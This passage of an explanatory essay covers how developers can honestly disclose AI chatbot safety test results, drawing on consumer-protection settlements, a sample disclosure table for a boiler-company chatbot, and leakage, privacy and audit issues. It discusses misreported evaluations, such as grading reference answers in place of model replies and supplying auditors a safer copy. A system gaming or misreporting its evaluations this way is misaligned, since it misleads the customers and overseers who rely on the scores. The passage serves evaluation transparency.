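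Consumer-protection law covers ordinary products that the rules for frontier models leave out. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive advertising. Companies need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and if they cite tests in an advertisement, they need at least the evidence it describes. The boiler company would have trouble defending "0% harmful replies in 1,000 tests" if graders had read only the engineers' answers, because none of those assessments would have tested the chatbot.

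The FTC's case against Workado was about a similar mismatch between evidence and claim. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for applying its 98.3% figure to text in general. The case concerned the choice of test material, and nobody alleged that the company had graded reference answers.

Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless the claims are accurate and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. The FTC did not impose a fine. The order doesn't prescribe a form for reporting test scores, but the requirement to keep evidence makes it harder for the company to lose track of where a score came from.

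Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies was more specific. It concerned the company's advertised rate of serious invented statements in hospital summaries, which the state's attorney general alleged might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine.

If Pieces advertises such a measure, it must now either explain clearly what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement doesn't suggest that Pieces graded expert-written summaries, but a company that did would have to say who wrote them to explain its calculation honestly.

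Each settlement binds only the company involved, and neither is a court ruling on how to evaluate AI. Both also came after the companies had advertised their figures. Consumer law can stop a misleading claim and discourage others, but a hospital needs to know the test conditions before it chooses software.

### A disclosure for the boiler chatbot

Suppose the boiler company tests the third version of its chatbot and wants customers to be able to interpret the result. It could publish the following.

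| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Response source | The chatbot wrote all 1,000 graded replies. Staff edited none of them. |
| System version | Version 3, on the public website from 9 to 13 November 2026, with its usual system prompt, filter and manual search |
| Questions | A random sample of opening questions that customers asked in October 2026, with personal details removed |
| History | None. Every question started a new conversation, so the test doesn't cover later turns. |
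| Selection rule | The first reply to each question counted. The company left out no questions and repeated none. |
| Grader | Two heating engineers read every reply, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Result and sample size | 40 harmful replies out of 1,000 (4%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 2.9% to 5.4%, assuming independent questions |
| Reference answers | Other engineers wrote 1,000 answers to check the grading rules. Graders found none harmful. These answers are not part of the chatbot's score. |

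The interval would be wider if many questions were near-copies. If the sample were worth only about 530 independent questions, as in the earlier example, the interval would run from roughly 2.5% to 6%. The engineers' judgments add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. The company could report how often the first two engineers disagreed, so readers can judge how much the result depends on the third.

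Some tests need longer entries. If the evaluator supplied earlier turns, the history entry should include who wrote them and why. If the chatbot wrote five replies, the selection entry should include who chose among them and whether that person had the answer key. If the filter replaced a dangerous reply with a warning, the graders should score the warning, because that is what the customer would see. The company could report the filter's interventions separately, as Vals AI did when it published scores for Claude Fable 5 with and without its fallback model.

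An advertisement can be much shorter. "Engineers judged 4% of 1,000 live replies harmful in November 2026" gives the source, sample and date, and the advertisement can link to the rest. Research papers already give this kind of information briefly. Encarnación and colleagues describe their access routes, login state, search settings, temperature and number of runs in a few paragraphs, and they also published their dataset.

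### Leakage, privacy and security

Developers have good reason not to publish every prompt and response. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. But the boiler company could publish nearly all the entries in its disclosure without revealing any questions. It could also release a small random sample of prompts and responses after each test, though it would have to write new questions to replace them before the next one.

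Outside testers also worry that their questions will leak, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may see them. Signatories of the EU code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent external evaluations without express permission. The foundation behind ARC-AGI did not test Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data-retention rule, and a similar promise might have met its objection.

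Real conversations make realistic test material, but publishing them could compromise users' privacy, because removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote a detailed account of an illness or a crisis. A developer can still publish how it sampled the conversations, how many it used and what share came from each topic. When OpenAI forecast misbehaviour from ChatGPT traffic, it similarly described its sample without releasing the users' messages. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could then check the developer's description against the conversations.

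A developer shouldn't publish a model's working instructions for a weapon just to prove that the model wrote them, and a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker. California lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from their published documents. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Developers seldom need to withhold the source of the responses or the number of prompts.

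Auditors can check what the public can't see, but they have to be independent and have suitable access. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, finds none with adequate qualifications, and takes the added uncertainty into account.

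An auditor could probably detect a complete substitution with fewer than 100 live replies if the boiler company had reported a 0% failure rate and the true rate was 4%. Smaller errors take far more replies to detect. If the company had reported 3%, the auditor would need about 2,500 for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The auditor also has to test the system that customers use. A company that supplies a special copy could send the wrong version by mistake or choose a safer one. Under the EU code, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. For a public chatbot, the auditor can ask the questions from a customer account without telling the company which account it is.
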